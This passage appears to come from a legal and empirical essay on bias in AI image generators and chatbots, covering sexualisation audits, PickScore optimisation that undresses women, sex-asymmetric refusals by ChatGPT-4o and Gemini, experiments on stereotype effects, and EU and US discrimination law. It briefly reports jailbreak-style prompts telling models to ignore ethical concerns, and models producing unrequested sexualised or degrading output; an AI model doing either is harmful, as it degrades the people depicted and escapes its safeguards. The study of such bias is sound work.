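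The same uncertainty affects some of the study's findings on age. The overall distribution, with 74% of age ratings between 18 and 34 and 2.4% under 18, does not depend on the disputed signs. The researchers also report that non-binary people with negative descriptions looked youngest, and they worry about the combination of youth and sexualisation. However, they analysed the age and sexualisation ratings separately, so they did not establish that the youngest-looking figures were also the most sexualised.

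*Adultification Bias in LLMs and Text-to-Image Models* (2025) gives more direct evidence. When Stable Diffusion prompts included the word "seductive" and an age of 18, raters estimated an average age of 15.9 for the resulting pictures. The study also compared Black and white girls, and its results suggest that narrowing the gap in sexualisation between the two groups may make both look more adult. That outcome would satisfy formal equality because the generator would treat both groups equally badly.

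### How a quality score can undress women

Abdel Magid and colleagues identified one way that image generators can produce sexualised pictures nobody asked for. Developers often use a reward model, a program that scores pictures for quality, to select a generator's best outputs or steer it towards better ones. One reward model, PickScore, was trained on the choices of anonymous users who typed prompts into a web app and picked the picture they preferred.

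The researchers wrote prompts such as "full body photo of a female eating a pizza", varying the sex, the ethnicity and 35 everyday settings. A generator drew a first picture from random noise ε. The researchers then adjusted the noise in 100 small steps to raise the score, looking for

ε* = arg max R(G(ε, p), p),

where p is the prompt, G(ε, p) is the resulting picture and R is its score. (A further term, omitted here, keeps the noise within a normal range.) The prompt and the generator stayed the same throughout, so any change in the picture came from the pursuit of a higher score.

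With PickScore, the share of NSFW pictures rose by an average of 19 percentage points for women and 7 for men. Skin exposure rose 2.3 times as much for women as for men. Some women who were clothed at first appeared without clothes later in the process, although the prompts described ordinary activities.

This before-and-after design removes some of the classifier's bias. If a classifier wrongly flags a fixed share of women's pictures, the error appears in both measurements and cancels out. The error does not cancel if the classifier reacts more strongly to the removal of a woman's shirt than a man's. But the skin measure does not depend on how a classifier scores raciness, and its results go in the same direction.

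The likely cause is the taste of the people whose choices trained PickScore. An earlier study had found child sexual abuse material in the dataset of those choices, so some of the app's users evidently wanted sexual images. Abdel Magid and colleagues did not test this explanation, and other reward models had smaller effects. They used only three fast, openly available generators and did not examine the effect of training a generator with PickScore. Still, the experiment shows how a developer could sexualise women by optimising for an innocuous goal such as "quality".

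### Filters that treat women differently

Providers usually respond to explicit output with filters that refuse certain requests or block certain pictures. A filter built on a classifier that rates women's bodies as racier than men's will block more harmless pictures of women. A health educator may be unable to generate an illustration of a breast examination but have no trouble generating one of a man's chest examination. Stable Diffusion's filter replaced flagged pictures with black squares, and because the generator sexualised Venezuelan women, users who asked for pictures of them got fewer usable ones.

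Audits can also measure refusals in text. In *Examining Multimodal Gender and Content Bias in ChatGPT-4o*, Balestri (2024) asked the chatbot for instructions on sexual, violent and drug-related acts, making each request 30 times. Four pairs of requests, three sexual and one about killing, differed only in whether they concerned a man or a woman. ChatGPT-4o complied with 55.8% of the requests about men and 6.7% of those about women, a roughly eightfold difference. Balestri reports the difference as 17.7 times more often, but that figure is the ratio of the odds.

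Balestri (2025), in *Gender and content bias in Large Language Models*, found a smaller gap in Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash Experimental. The table below separates the sexual requests from those about killing and shows how often each model complied:

| Requests | ChatGPT-4o, about men | ChatGPT-4o, about women | Gemini 2.0, about men | Gemini 2.0, about women |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sexual (three pairs) | 48% | 9% | 60% | 29% |
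| Killing (one pair) | 80% | 0% | 93% | 47% |

Both models were also stricter about sex than about violence and drugs. ChatGPT-4o complied with 37% of all sexual requests and 69% of violent or drug-related ones, while Gemini complied with 54% and 72% respectively.

Four pairs are a small basis for a claim about women in general, however often the tester repeats them. All four favoured men in both models, but if a coin toss decided each pair, all four would favour men one time in 16. The requests also included instructions to ignore ethical concerns, so the figures show how easily such instructions overcame the safeguards, not how the models treat ordinary users. In a separate test with pictures, ChatGPT-4o added corpses to a disaster scene but refused to add a half-naked man or woman, which shows strictness about nudity but no difference between the sexes.

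Balestri suspects that companies fear bad publicity and legal liability over content about women, especially after scandals involving fake pornography. This is plausible, but he could not inspect either company's rules. It is also unclear who loses from the asymmetry. Refusing to explain how to kill a woman while explaining how to kill a man protects women better than men. Refusing to discuss sex involving women's bodies has a less clear effect, because it may prevent degrading material but also blocks frank information that women might want.

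### Who asked for the picture, and whom it shows

Audits often pool pictures that the law would treat differently. Sexualisation is unrequested when a user asks for a picture of a woman eating a pizza and gets a picture of a naked woman. This is the clearest case for a complaint about depiction, because only the companies behind the generator can have caused the degradation. The 22% reported by Dinkar and colleagues does not measure unrequested sexualisation, because their positive adjectives included "alluring" and "voluptuous", and a sexualised picture may be a fair reading of a request for an alluring person.

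When an adult user asks for sexual content and gets it, a complaint has to be about the content itself, as in older disputes over pornography. If the provider refuses, the complaint looks more like an ordinary one about access to a service, though it is not obvious that the provider has treated any user less favourably because of their sex. The filters in Balestri's tests responded to the sex of the person described, not the sex of the user, so a man and a woman who each ask for a picture of a nude woman get the same refusal.

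A sexual image of a real person has an identifiable victim, whoever requested it. Balestri recounts that in January 2024, explicit AI-generated images of Taylor Swift drew millions of views on social media. Someone in her position does not have to show how generators portray women as a group, and specific laws on intimate images may help her.

Heikkilä supplied selfies and asked for portraits, and the app produced avatars that showed her undressed, which no user had requested. A law aimed at people who deliberately make or share such images of a real person would have no obvious defendant in her case.

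## What stereotyped depictions do to the people who see them

Most legal tests require a disadvantage that the practice caused, and a count of skewed pictures does not show one. To trace a disadvantage to an image generator, a claimant has to establish four links. People must see the pictures (exposure), and the pictures must change what they think about women or men (belief). That belief must alter something they do, such as whom they interview or which course they apply for (decision). Those decisions must leave someone with a worse job, lower pay or fewer chances (outcome).

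### Exposure

*How human–AI feedback loops alter human perceptual, emotional and social judgements* (Glickman and Sharot, 2024) cites an estimate that 15 billion AI-generated images circulate online. The estimate does not show how many of them depict people at work or how often anyone looks at them. Many people see generated images without prompting for them, in advertisements, on news sites and in colleagues' slides.

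AI-generated pictures also add to a stock of images that was already skewed. Guilbeault, Delecourt and colleagues (2024), in *Online images amplify gender bias*, collected Google's top 100 images for each of 3,495 social categories, such as "nurse" and "neighbour". For the 685 occupations they could match with official statistics, the average gender balance was equivalent to about 57% men in the pictures and 54% in the American workforce. *Inclusive content reduces racial and gender biases* (2024) examined over 300,000 images from five decades of fashion magazines and film posters, which tended to show women's whole bodies and men's faces. Rohrbach et al. (2026) found that women consistently appeared less often than men in Google image searches about politics, although they describe their overall evidence of under-representation as mixed.

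A generator's effect therefore depends on what its pictures replace. If a teacher would otherwise have used stock photographs in which 10% of the chief executives are women, switching to the invented generator, with 8%, changes almost nothing. The switch matters much more if she would have used a textbook with an even split. A generator that mostly draws women, as Gemini did in Balestri's audit, might push viewers' beliefs the other way. None of the experiments described below compares a generator's pictures with a search engine's pictures of the same job, so they cannot show how much more generators affect beliefs than search engines already do.

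### From pictures to beliefs

The most direct test comes from *AI-generated faces influence gender stereotypes and racial homogenization* (AlDahoul, Rahwan and Zaki, 2024), which reports four preregistered experiments with American participants. In the experiment on gender, each participant looked at six AI-generated pictures of accountants, mathematicians or tailors and noted each figure's apparent age, sex and race. Some saw six men, and others saw three men and three women. They then estimated what percentage of Americans in that job are men. Another 135 people made the same estimate without seeing any pictures. Compared with this group, participants who saw six men gave higher estimates, and those who saw the mixed set gave lower ones.

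AlDahoul and colleagues told some participants that AI had made the pictures and others that an artist had. The label made no significant difference, and they conclude that the content of the pictures accounts for the whole effect. This conclusion is too strong, because they planned their samples to detect medium-sized effects (half a standard deviation) and could have missed a small effect of the label. But the result gives little support to the hope that viewers will discount a picture once they know AI made it. The study also provides the kind of evidence Chien and Danks ask for, because it measures a change in viewers' beliefs.

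Glickman and Sharot found that the effect carries over to photographs of real people. They repeatedly showed 100 participants six faces (a man and a woman from each of three racial groups) and asked which person was most likely to be a financial manager. Participants chose the white man 32% of the time, about twice the rate expected by chance. They then looked at Stable Diffusion's pictures of financial managers, 85% of which showed white men. When they repeated the task, they chose white men more often. Participants who had looked at abstract patterns instead did not.

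Ordinary image searches have a similar effect, though a modest one. Guilbeault and colleagues asked people to look up 22 occupations each, and 423 completed the task. One group searched Google Images, another searched Google News for written descriptions, and a control group searched for unrelated things such as apples and guitars. Everyone then rated which gender they associated with each occupation on a slider from −1 (female) to 1 (male). On average, the image group placed the slider 0.06 further from the neutral midpoint than either of the other groups, or 3% of the slider's length. Reading news text had practically no effect. *Representativeness and face-ism* reports that an earlier study by Kay (2015) found image search results could shift people's estimates of the gender balance in an occupation by about 7%.

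Researchers took nearly all these measurements within minutes of showing people the pictures. The exception is an implicit association test that Guilbeault and colleagues repeated three days later. The test measures how much faster people sort words when men share a key with science and women with the liberal arts than when the pairing is reversed. After three days, only the image group still showed significantly more bias than the control group. In an article from Stanford (2024), Guilbeault says the effect is "not a flash in the pan", but the paper calls the implicit results "suggestive", because researchers dispute the test's reliability and the scores were less stable across the team's two studies than the slider ratings were. Three days is also too short to show whether the effect lasts over a career.

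Pictures can also change beliefs about age. In *Age and gender distortion in online media and large language models* (Guilbeault, Delecourt and Desikan, 2025), 459 people completed a similar task. Those in the image group uploaded a picture for each occupation and estimated the average age of people who do that job. The paper reports that estimates were 5.46 years lower when the picture showed a woman than when it showed a man.

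Other figures in the paper suggest a smaller effect. Compared with the control group's age estimates, those in the image group were 1.75 years lower after a picture of a woman and 0.64 years higher after a picture of a man, a gap of 2.4 years. Much of this gap may have existed before the search, since control participants already thought that people were 2.15 years younger in jobs they considered female. The image search widened that difference by 0.84 years. Participants also chose which picture to upload, so someone who already imagined young women in a job may have picked a photograph to match.

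### From beliefs to decisions

*Propagation of societal gender inequality by internet search algorithms* (Vlasceanu and Amodio, 2022) tested the second and third links together. The study used four occupations that few Americans know, including peruker (a wig maker) and lapidary (a gem cutter), so that participants would have few existing beliefs about who does them. Each of 130 participants saw image search results for all four. The images showed 90% men for some occupations and an even split of men and women for the others. These proportions matched real search results for "person" in countries with high and low gender inequality, respectively.

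Before seeing the results, participants tended to assume that a peruker or a lapidary was a man. Afterwards, they thought a woman more likely in 58% of cases if the results were balanced and in 31% if they were mostly male. They then chose whom to hire from photographs of a male and a female applicant. The paper's test statistics imply that they chose the woman about 64% of the time after balanced results and 39% after mostly male ones.

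The researchers estimated how much of this 25-point gap resulted from changed beliefs. The calculation multiplies the effects along the chain and adds whatever is left over:

effect on hiring = (effect of pictures on belief × effect of belief on hiring) + direct effect

≈ (0.27 × 0.61) + 0.08 ≈ 0.25.

On these figures, belief accounted for about two thirds of the effect. This share is less certain than the total effect, because the researchers randomly assigned the pictures but could not randomly assign beliefs. A participant who generally favours women might both imagine a female lapidary and hire one, which would inflate the 0.61.

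It is harder to say whether the mostly male pictures did harm. Participants' beliefs barely changed after they saw those pictures, but shifted towards women after they saw the balanced ones. In a follow-up with 137 people, pictures with 90% men did shift beliefs towards men, but pictures with 70% women caused a larger shift towards women. Because nobody chose an applicant before seeing the pictures, the experiment cannot show whether male-dominated results reduced the number of women chosen for jobs or whether balanced results increased it. A claimant would need to know this because she has to show that she lost something.

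The effect would probably be smaller in real recruitment. People have had decades to form impressions of nurses and chief executives, so a page of pictures should influence their views of those jobs less than their views of an unfamiliar one, such as peruker. Recruiters also see qualifications and references, whereas these participants had little to go on except two photographs, and their hiring decisions were hypothetical. Vlasceanu and Amodio describe the work as a proof of concept.

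*Stereotypical bias amplification and reversal in an experimental model of human interaction* (Allan, Azcona and colleagues, 2025) reports four experiments on the effects of generated text, with 782 people in total. Participants looked at photographs of strangers and chose the character traits that best fitted their first impressions. They did this alone, then with advice that supposedly came from an AI system that had analysed the face. Stereotyped advice made their choices more stereotyped, and advice that contradicted the stereotypes reversed their original bias.

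People accepted the stereotyped advice more readily. In the second experiment, the 191 participants' choices reflected 46% of the bias in stereotyped advice and 29% of the bias in advice that went against stereotypes. In the last two experiments, GPT-3.5 wrote the advice as short character descriptions, and the amplification and reversal occurred again. The researchers supplied the traits the model had to use and made the advice consistently stereotyped or consistently the opposite. The experiments therefore show what consistently one-sided advice can do, but they do not measure the effect of the milder mixture in ordinary generated text.

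Advice may influence people more than illustrations do. In another of Glickman and Sharot's experiments, participants judged whether groups of faces looked more happy or more sad, then saw a biased AI system's answer. When it disagreed with them, they changed their minds 33% of the time if they knew it was an AI and 17% if they thought it was a person. But in the experiments by AlDahoul and colleagues, attributing the pictures to AI made no detectable difference. A likely reason is that advice is presented as the right answer, whereas a picture of an accountant is not presented as a statement about accountants in general. If so, a chatbot poses a greater risk when it recommends candidates than when it illustrates a slide.

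A chatbot can also make the assessment itself, without influencing a human viewer. For the résumé experiment in their 2025 paper, Guilbeault and colleagues had ChatGPT (GPT-4o mini) write 34,560 résumés for people with male or female names in 54 occupations. The women it invented were on average 1.6 years younger than the men and had 0.9 fewer years of relevant experience. ChatGPT then scored the résumés from 1 to 100. Older applicants scored higher, and each additional year of age raised a man's score by 0.04 points more than a woman's. Over 30 years the difference is 1.2 points, which would matter only to an employer who shortlists on very small differences. Young women scored higher than young men. The experiment shows that a stereotype in generated text can reappear in the same model's evaluations, but it does not test how depictions affect human recruiters.

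The same paper's abstract states that searching for images also amplifies bias in people's hiring preferences. The main evidence is that occupations participants associated with women also had lower ideal hiring ages (r = 0.58). But those ages came from the control group, which had not searched for pictures of any occupation, so they are not evidence of how such pictures affect people.

Research on job advertisements is closer to real decisions. *Balancing Gender Bias in Job Advertisements With Text-Level Bias Mitigation* cites work by Bem and Bem and by Kuhn and colleagues showing that explicitly gendered wording discourages qualified people of the other sex from applying. A woman who reads such an advertisement learns something about that employer and may be right that applying would waste her time, whereas a chatbot's picture of an engineer gives her no information about any employer.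 A recruitment poster that uses the generated picture falls somewhere in between, because the employer chose the picture.

### People who see their own group stereotyped

Depictions may also affect the people they are supposed to represent. The 14 Stable Diffusion users whom Ghosh and colleagues interviewed objected to more than sexualised pictures. A Canadian man of Asian descent found nobody who looked like him among the pictures of Canadians and called this "pretty sad". A non-binary participant from Britain said the generator portrayed non-binary people as "women-lite". An Indian city-dweller thought it reasonable for most of the pictures to show rural people, since most Indians live in the countryside, but he had still expected one or two that resembled him.

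Such reactions may be enough for a legal test based on dignity, but the interviews do not show that the feelings last or change what people do later. The researchers also chose prompts that matched each participant's identity and asked them to study 50 pictures at a time, a more intense encounter than most users will have. Shieh and colleagues go further and describe the stereotypes in their generated texts as known to inflict psychological harm, but they base this on earlier research about such stereotypes and did not test the texts on readers.

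Authors who expect lasting effects often cite stereotype threat, the theory that people perform worse when they fear confirming a negative stereotype about their group. Mucher and colleagues begin their audit with an imagined third-grader who repeatedly asks her school's AI system for "a lawyer" and sees only white men. They cite Steele and Aronson's 1995 study, which reported this effect on African American students' test performance, as evidence that awareness of stereotypes impairs performance.

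Later attempts to replicate stereotype threat have had mixed results. Flore, Mulder and Wicherts (2018) committed to their analysis in advance, gave a mathematics test to more than 2,000 Dutch secondary-school students, and found no overall effect on girls' scores. The theory may still hold for other groups or in other conditions. But the typical experiment reminds people of a stereotype just before a test, so even a successful replication would be weak evidence about how pictures of lawyers affect a girl who saw them a month earlier.

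### Sexualised media

Research on sexualised media is much older than image generators. In *Sexualizing Media Use and Self-Objectification* (2018), Karsay, Knoll and Matthes combined 50 studies of whether such media lead people to view their own bodies as objects for others to look at, and found an average correlation of 0.19. This accounts for less than 4% of the variation between people (0.19² ≈ 0.036), but a small average effect can still matter if millions of people see the material.

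Other researchers doubt that there is much of an effect. *Does Sexualization in Video Games Cause Harm in Players?* (Ferguson et al., 2022) found that sexualization in games had an average correlation of 0.08 with poorer well-being or body image and 0.04 with sexist attitudes. Neither was statistically significant, and the better-designed studies tended to find smaller effects. The two reviews do not directly contradict each other, because they cover different media and mostly different outcomes.

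Causation is also in dispute. Surveys cannot easily separate the effect of sexualised media from the possibility that people who already worry about their appearance seek it out. Experiments avoid this problem, but they usually measure reactions shortly after a single viewing. Neither review covers generated pictures. Their outcome measures also largely miss what angered the Venezuelan woman in the interviews, which was how a widely used product portrays women from her country.

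### Outcomes and how to measure them

Claims about the last link go well beyond the evidence. Walsh quotes a co-author of the 2025 age study as saying that the distortions "could be widening gaps in the labor market", but the study did not measure pay, promotion or employment. Vlasceanu and Amodio found that searches for "person" returned a higher proportion of men in countries with more gender inequality, first in 37 countries and then in 52. But this correlation could exist even if the pictures had no effect on inequality, because unequal societies may produce more pictures of men.

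A convincing study would randomly assign institutions such as schools or careers services to use one of three tools for a year: an image generator with typical skews, one adjusted to be more balanced, or an ordinary image search. The image search group would show whether generators add anything to what people already see. The researchers would check administrative records for which courses students chose, which jobs they applied for and who got an interview.

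Such a study would have to be large. To have an 80% chance of detecting a difference d between two proportions close to p, a researcher needs roughly

n = 16 × p(1−p) / d²

people in each group. If p is 0.5, a difference of 25 percentage points, like the one in the wig-maker experiment, requires only 64 people per group. A difference of 2 points, which is more plausible outside the laboratory, requires 10,000. Assigning whole schools increases the number further, because students at the same school resemble one another. With 50 students per school and a correlation of 0.02 between schoolmates, it roughly doubles.

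Allan and colleagues point out that it would also be unethical for researchers to use a biased system in consequential decisions just to see what happens. A provider that had already decided to introduce a more balanced version could avoid this problem by giving it to randomly chosen institutions a year before the others and comparing the two groups during that year.

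## Scope, direct discrimination and harassment: which generated outputs they cover

The first question is material scope, which is whether an equality statute applies where the pictures appeared. If none does, neither the tester's counts nor proof that the pictures changed anyone's beliefs will help a claimant. Whether the output amounts to direct discrimination or harassment matters only if a statute applies.

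### Which fields EU law covers

The European Union legislates on equality mostly through directives, which member states must turn into national law. Four of them matter here:

| Directive | Protected grounds | Fields | Excludes media content? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Racial Equality Directive (2000/43) | Racial or ethnic origin | Employment, social protection, education, goods and services | No |
| Employment Equality Directive (2000/78) | Religion or belief, disability, age, sexual orientation | Employment and vocational training | No |
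| Goods and Services Directive (2004/113) | Sex | Goods and services available to the public | Yes, along with advertising and education |
| Recast Equal Treatment Directive (2006/54) | Sex | Employment, vocational training, occupational pensions | No |

Protection therefore depends on the ground of discrimination as well as the setting. The Racial Equality Directive applies if an online shop's chatbot insults customers because of their ethnic origin, but none of the four directives applies if it insults them because of their religion or sexual orientation, since EU law covers those grounds only in employment. National law may go further, as it does in Germany. The Goods and Services Directive also excludes education, so a girl who sees the nurse pictures in a school presentation cannot rely on it.

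A service must also be available to the public. *Generative Discrimination* (Hacker, Zuiderveen Borgesius and colleagues, 2024), a chapter for an Oxford handbook, gives the example of a law firm that adapts a language model to draft individually negotiated contracts. Only a few parties use the model, so its output may count as neither employment nor a service available to the public.

### Is a chatbot's output a service or media content?

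Under Article 3(3), the Goods and Services Directive "shall not apply to the content of media and advertising nor to education". An early European Commission draft would have covered the portrayal of women in the media, but the Commission dropped that part after publishers and advertisers objected.

The directive does not define "media", and its drafters were thinking of newspapers and broadcasters. There is a good argument that a generator is a service rather than media. Its user receives something made to order, as a portrait photographer's customer does. Free access makes no difference, because EU law can treat a service as paid for when advertisers cover the cost. The European Media Freedom Act of 2024 defines media services as those that offer programmes or press publications to the general public under a provider's editorial responsibility. A chatbot's reply seems to fit this definition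 poorly, because nobody edits it before it appears and usually only one person reads it.

On the other hand, the user still receives text or a picture. Someone who needs an illustration of a chief executive could instead take one from a magazine's archive, and the exclusion would protect the magazine. It is not obvious why the same picture should lose that protection because an AI system generated it on request.

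It is probably most workable to accept that the output can be both a service and media content. The directive excludes media content but not everything a media company does, so a newspaper that refused to sell subscriptions to women would still breach it. By analogy, a chatbot's treatment of its own user, such as insulting her, is part of the service, whereas its portrayal of women in general looks more like content. If someone then prints a generated picture in a magazine or an advertisement, the exclusion applies to that publication.

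The Court of Justice, the EU's highest court, usually reads exceptions to equal treatment narrowly, which might favour claimants. But Hacker and colleagues found hardly any case law on discrimination by AI systems of any kind, and they call their analysis exploratory. They argue that a public chatbot is typically a service but do not discuss Article 3(3), which is a serious omission for claims about sex.

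The Recast Directive, which covers employment, has no exclusion for media or advertising, so an employer can't defend a generated picture on a recruitment poster by calling it advertising.

### Scope in the United States

American federal law is also divided by sector. Xiang (2024), in *Fairness & Privacy in an Age of Generative AI*, lists separate statutes for employment, credit, housing and public accommodations, such as hotels and restaurants. Meta's settlement with the federal housing department over the delivery of housing advertisements reflects this division. Meta agreed to remove age and gender targeting from advertisements for housing, jobs and credit, but not from other advertisements.

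Title II of the Civil Rights Act of 1964, the federal public accommodations statute, may not reach a chatbot's outputs. It covers race, colour, religion and national origin but not sex, and the establishments it lists are physical places. In *Noah v. AOL Time Warner* (2003), a Muslim subscriber complained about anti-Muslim abuse in AOL's chat rooms. A federal court in Virginia dismissed the case, partly because it did not consider a chat room a place of public accommodation. Some state laws are broader, including California's Unruh Act, which forbids businesses to discriminate by sex.

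Xiang concludes that representational harm is generally not actionable in the United States unless it leads to allocative harm. On her reading, American anti-discrimination law recognises no harm when a generator draws stereotypically Muslim men in response to the prompt "terrorist".

### Statements that discriminate without a victim

Direct discrimination usually requires someone whom an employer or business has treated badly. Two Court of Justice rulings relaxed this requirement, and they are the most promising precedents for a claim about depictions.

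In *Feryn* (2008), a director of a Belgian company that sold and installed garage doors said publicly that it needed fitters but would not hire "immigrants", because customers did not want them in their homes. Belgium's equality body sued, although it could not identify anyone the company had turned away. The Court held that the statement was itself direct discrimination in recruitment, since it was likely to deter some people from applying. The statement also created a presumption that the company's hiring policy was discriminatory, which the company could rebut by showing that its actual practice was different.

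*Associazione Avvocatura per i diritti LGBTI* (2020) concerned an Italian lawyer who said on a radio programme that he would never want to employ a gay person at his firm, although he was not recruiting at the time. An association of lawyers that defends LGBTI rights sued him. The Court held that his remarks could still fall under "conditions for access to employment" if their link to the firm's recruitment policy was not merely hypothetical. It also held that national law may allow such an association to claim damages even when there is no identifiable victim.

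Hacker and colleagues derive three conditions from the rulings. The statement must have a real link to an employer's recruitment policy, it must have a decisive influence on hiring (or at least appear to the affected group to have one), and it must be public. In its 2020 judgment, the Court applied the second condition to the speaker, who must have a decisive influence on recruitment or be someone others could believe has it. In *Asociația Accept* (2013), it had already accepted that appearances can matter. A man whom the public saw as the boss of a Romanian football club had ruled out signing a gay player, although he had no legal power to recruit for it.

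Hacker and colleagues test these conditions on a chatbot that writes "homosexual persons should not be hired". They think publicity is the easiest condition to meet, even in a private conversation. A job candidate who reads the sentence can infer that the model tells other people the same thing, and the sentence may deter her as much as a radio broadcast would. They call this "technology-mediated publicity by iteration". The sentence usually fails the other two conditions, because it isn't about a particular employer's vacancies and people don't think the chatbot decides whom a company hires.

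A stereotyped picture is even less likely to count as direct discrimination. The invented generator's 92 male chief executives don't refer to any employer, so they have no link to a recruitment policy. People who see them have no reason to think that the generator, or the company that runs it, decides who becomes a chief executive elsewhere. The Belgian director and the Italian lawyer also announced whom they would refuse, and a picture of a man at a desk contains no such statement. It may well discourage a girl from a career in business, but *Feryn* concerned people whom a particular employer had discouraged from applying to it.

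The result could change if the employer supplies the output. Hacker and colleagues make an exception for systems built for recruitment or trained on a company's past hiring decisions. Suppose a bank's careers page has a chatbot that illustrates each vacancy and draws only men as traders. The pictures are public and have a real link to the bank's recruitment, and applicants may assume the bank approved them. A court would still have to infer from the pictures that the bank refuses to hire women, which is a large step. If the chatbot also told female visitors that they would be happier in human resources, the case would look much more like *Feryn*.

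Hacker and colleagues also expect direct discrimination to be easier to prove when a system recommends what people should buy or book, because the link to an actual transaction is closer.

### When the customer is in the picture

The Lensa avatars could support a more ordinary claim that does not rely on *Feryn*. Heikkilä was a real customer of a service open to the public. The app depicted her undressed and her male colleagues as astronauts and inventors, which provides the comparison that direct discrimination requires. The person depicted by a selfie app is normally also the customer, unlike in Balestri's tests of content filters.

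The company would probably reply that it ran the same software on everyone's photographs. That reply is weaker in Europe than in the United States, because EU law does not require intent to discriminate. Xiang notes that some EU scholars think direct discrimination claims against AI developers may be possible for this reason. But if a court regarded the app as a neutral practice that affected women worse, it would treat the case as indirect discrimination.

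Heikkilä would also have to show that an unwanted picture counts as less favourable treatment, even though she received all the avatars she had ordered. According to Hacker and colleagues, the disadvantage can be immaterial, and two German cases suggest where the limit lies. In 2018 the Federal Court of Justice rejected a claim by a woman whose savings bank used the masculine word for "customer" on its forms, finding that she had suffered no disadvantage because Germans commonly use the masculine form for people of any sex. In 2021 a Frankfurt court held that a railway company had discriminated directly against non-binary customers, because its website made customers choose between "Mr" and "Ms" and so forced non-binary people to deny their identity.

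A chatbot that calls every doctor "he" resembles the bank's forms, so a claim about it would probably fail in Germany. The avatars are closer to the railway case, since the app gave an individual customer a false and degrading image of herself. I expect a European court would take a claim about them seriously.

EU law allows some differences of treatment by sex in services, such as women-only parking spaces, if they pursue a legitimate aim by proportionate means. Hacker and colleagues would reject a company's excuse that balanced training data was hard to find and that its model merely reflects the world, because equality law exists partly to stop people from repeating old biases because they are customary. They expect the developer at least to make reasonable efforts to diversify the output.

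### Stereotypes as evidence

*Price Waterhouse v. Hopkins* (1989), a famous American case about stereotyping, gives less support to claims about depictions than its reputation suggests. Ann Hopkins, a senior manager at an accounting firm, had helped it win a large government contract. In 1982 she was the only woman among 88 candidates for partnership. The firm put her candidacy on hold and later declined to propose her again. One partner had described her as "macho" and another had recommended "a course at charm school". The partner who explained the decision advised her to walk, talk and dress more femininely and to wear make-up and jewellery.

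Hopkins sued under Title VII, the federal statute on employment discrimination. Four of the nine Supreme Court justices joined the leading opinion, which said that "stereotyped remarks can certainly be evidence that gender played a part". She still had to show that the firm had relied on her sex in its partnership decision. If the partners had made the same remarks but promoted her, she would have had no claim about the partnership.

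Generated text can play the same role. Xiang imagines a manager who uses a language model to write performance reviews, and the reviews describe women as "good team players" and men as "strong leaders". If the firm bases promotions on those reviews, the wording is part of the decision. A prompt can also be evidence of what a manager thinks, whatever the model writes in reply. For example, a manager might ask for a review of an employee who would be great for promotion "if she weren't pregnant".

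Pictures made for other purposes are much weaker evidence than the remarks about Hopkins, which came from people who took part in the decision. If a manager's slides show only male engineers because a generator drew them that way, they are better evidence of the generator's skew than of the manager's attitudes. They become more useful to a claimant if the manager rejected balanced pictures and kept asking for men, or carried on after someone told him about the skew.

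### What harassment requires

Harassment is the most promising category for offensive output because a claimant doesn't have to compare their treatment with someone else's or show that an application was refused. Hacker and colleagues divide the EU definition into four elements. The conduct must be unwanted, relate to a protected ground, have the purpose or effect of violating a person's dignity, and create an intimidating, hostile, degrading, humiliating or offensive environment.

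Whether output is unwanted depends on what the user asked for. If a woman asks for a picture of someone eating a pizza and gets a picture of a naked woman, the output is unwanted. Someone who spends an hour prompting a chatbot to insult women will find it hard to argue that the insults were unwanted, but a colleague who comes across them later could.

The link to a protected ground is rarely in doubt when the output sexualises women or insults an ethnic group.

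The dignity requirement for harassment separates degrading output from output that is merely skewed. "Do not hire" followed by the name of a group denies the worth of its members. A single picture of a male chief executive does not deny anyone's worth, and a hundred such pictures do so only by implication. A harmful effect is enough for harassment, so the model does not need to have a purpose.

The environment is the hardest element to prove. One act is usually not enough, and courts look at how much of the person's surroundings the conduct affects. In 2009 Germany's Federal Labour Court found that xenophobic graffiti in a workplace toilet, which the employer had failed to remove, did not create a hostile environment because it affected only a small part of the workplace. Hacker and colleagues call the judgment controversial and distinguish the graffiti from an insult by a chatbot, which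 appears at the centre of the service because the conversation is the service itself.

They also answer the objection that a private conversation is a single event. A model that produces a degrading sentence once will probably produce it again for others, and the person who reads it has to assume so. They propose that courts presume this repetition unless the companies prove that the sentence was an absolute outlier.

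Arithmetic supports the presumption. If a chatbot writes a certain insult once in 100,000 replies and gives ten million replies a day, about 100 people will see the insult every day. But at that scale almost no output is an absolute outlier, so the presumption is too easy to meet. A court would learn much more from an audit that measures how often the insult appears.

It is also uncertain whether repeating an insult to different strangers can create an environment for any one of them. The woman in the parcel depot passes the nude calendars every day, whereas a hundred people who each read one insult at home have only a brief experience and don't see the others' screens. Hacker and colleagues would say that knowing about the repetition makes the service hostile. This is plausible for someone who relies on the chatbot every day, but less so for someone who used it once.

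Scope limits their argument too. Their main examples are hostile sentences about gay people and about Muslims, and they conclude that such output in a public chatbot can be harassment because the chatbot is a service. They acknowledge in a footnote on justification that, for sexual orientation and religion, the EU directives do not cover services, so those examples depend on national laws like Germany's. Their argument would apply to an insult based on ethnic origin without relying on such national laws.

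The two directives on sex equality contain a second definition, of sexual harassment, which sexualised output can satisfy more easily. It covers unwanted verbal, non-verbal or physical conduct of a sexual nature that violates a person's dignity, "in particular" when it creates a hostile environment. The words "in particular" suggest that such an environment is typical but not essential, so a single sufficiently degrading picture could be enough.

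### Sexualised output in three settings

Suppose an employer gives its marketing staff the invented image generator, which draws 30% of working women in revealing clothes. An employee who needs ten pictures of women at work has a 97% chance of getting at least one such picture (1 − 0.7¹⁰). If her job requires her to use the tool every week, and her employer does nothing after she complains, the pictures become a regular part of her working life, which makes them more like the depot's calendars than the graffiti in the toilet. Mildly revealing clothes may still fall short of a violation of dignity, but nudity would be a strong case. In the United States, Title VII would also cover the situation if the pictures were severe or pervasive enough to alter her working conditions.

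When a service is offered to the public, the strength of the claim depends on who is in the picture. If a selfie app depicts a customer undressed, she can say that the company violated her own dignity, and she can rely on the definition of sexual harassment. The Venezuelan woman in Ghosh and colleagues' interviews would have more difficulty, because the generator sexualised imaginary women from her country and its developer could invoke the media exclusion against a claim based on sex. A claim based on ethnic origin would avoid the exclusion, but nationality alone is not a ground under the Racial Equality Directive.

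Hacker and colleagues argue that people in her position could rely on *Coleman* (2008), in which the Court of Justice extended protection against harassment to the mother of a disabled child. They infer that members of a group can claim when the immediate target is another member, if the effect on them is severe enough. This goes well beyond the case, because Sharon Coleman said that her employer had mistreated her personally over her son's disability, whereas a bystander complains about how a company portrayed another person.

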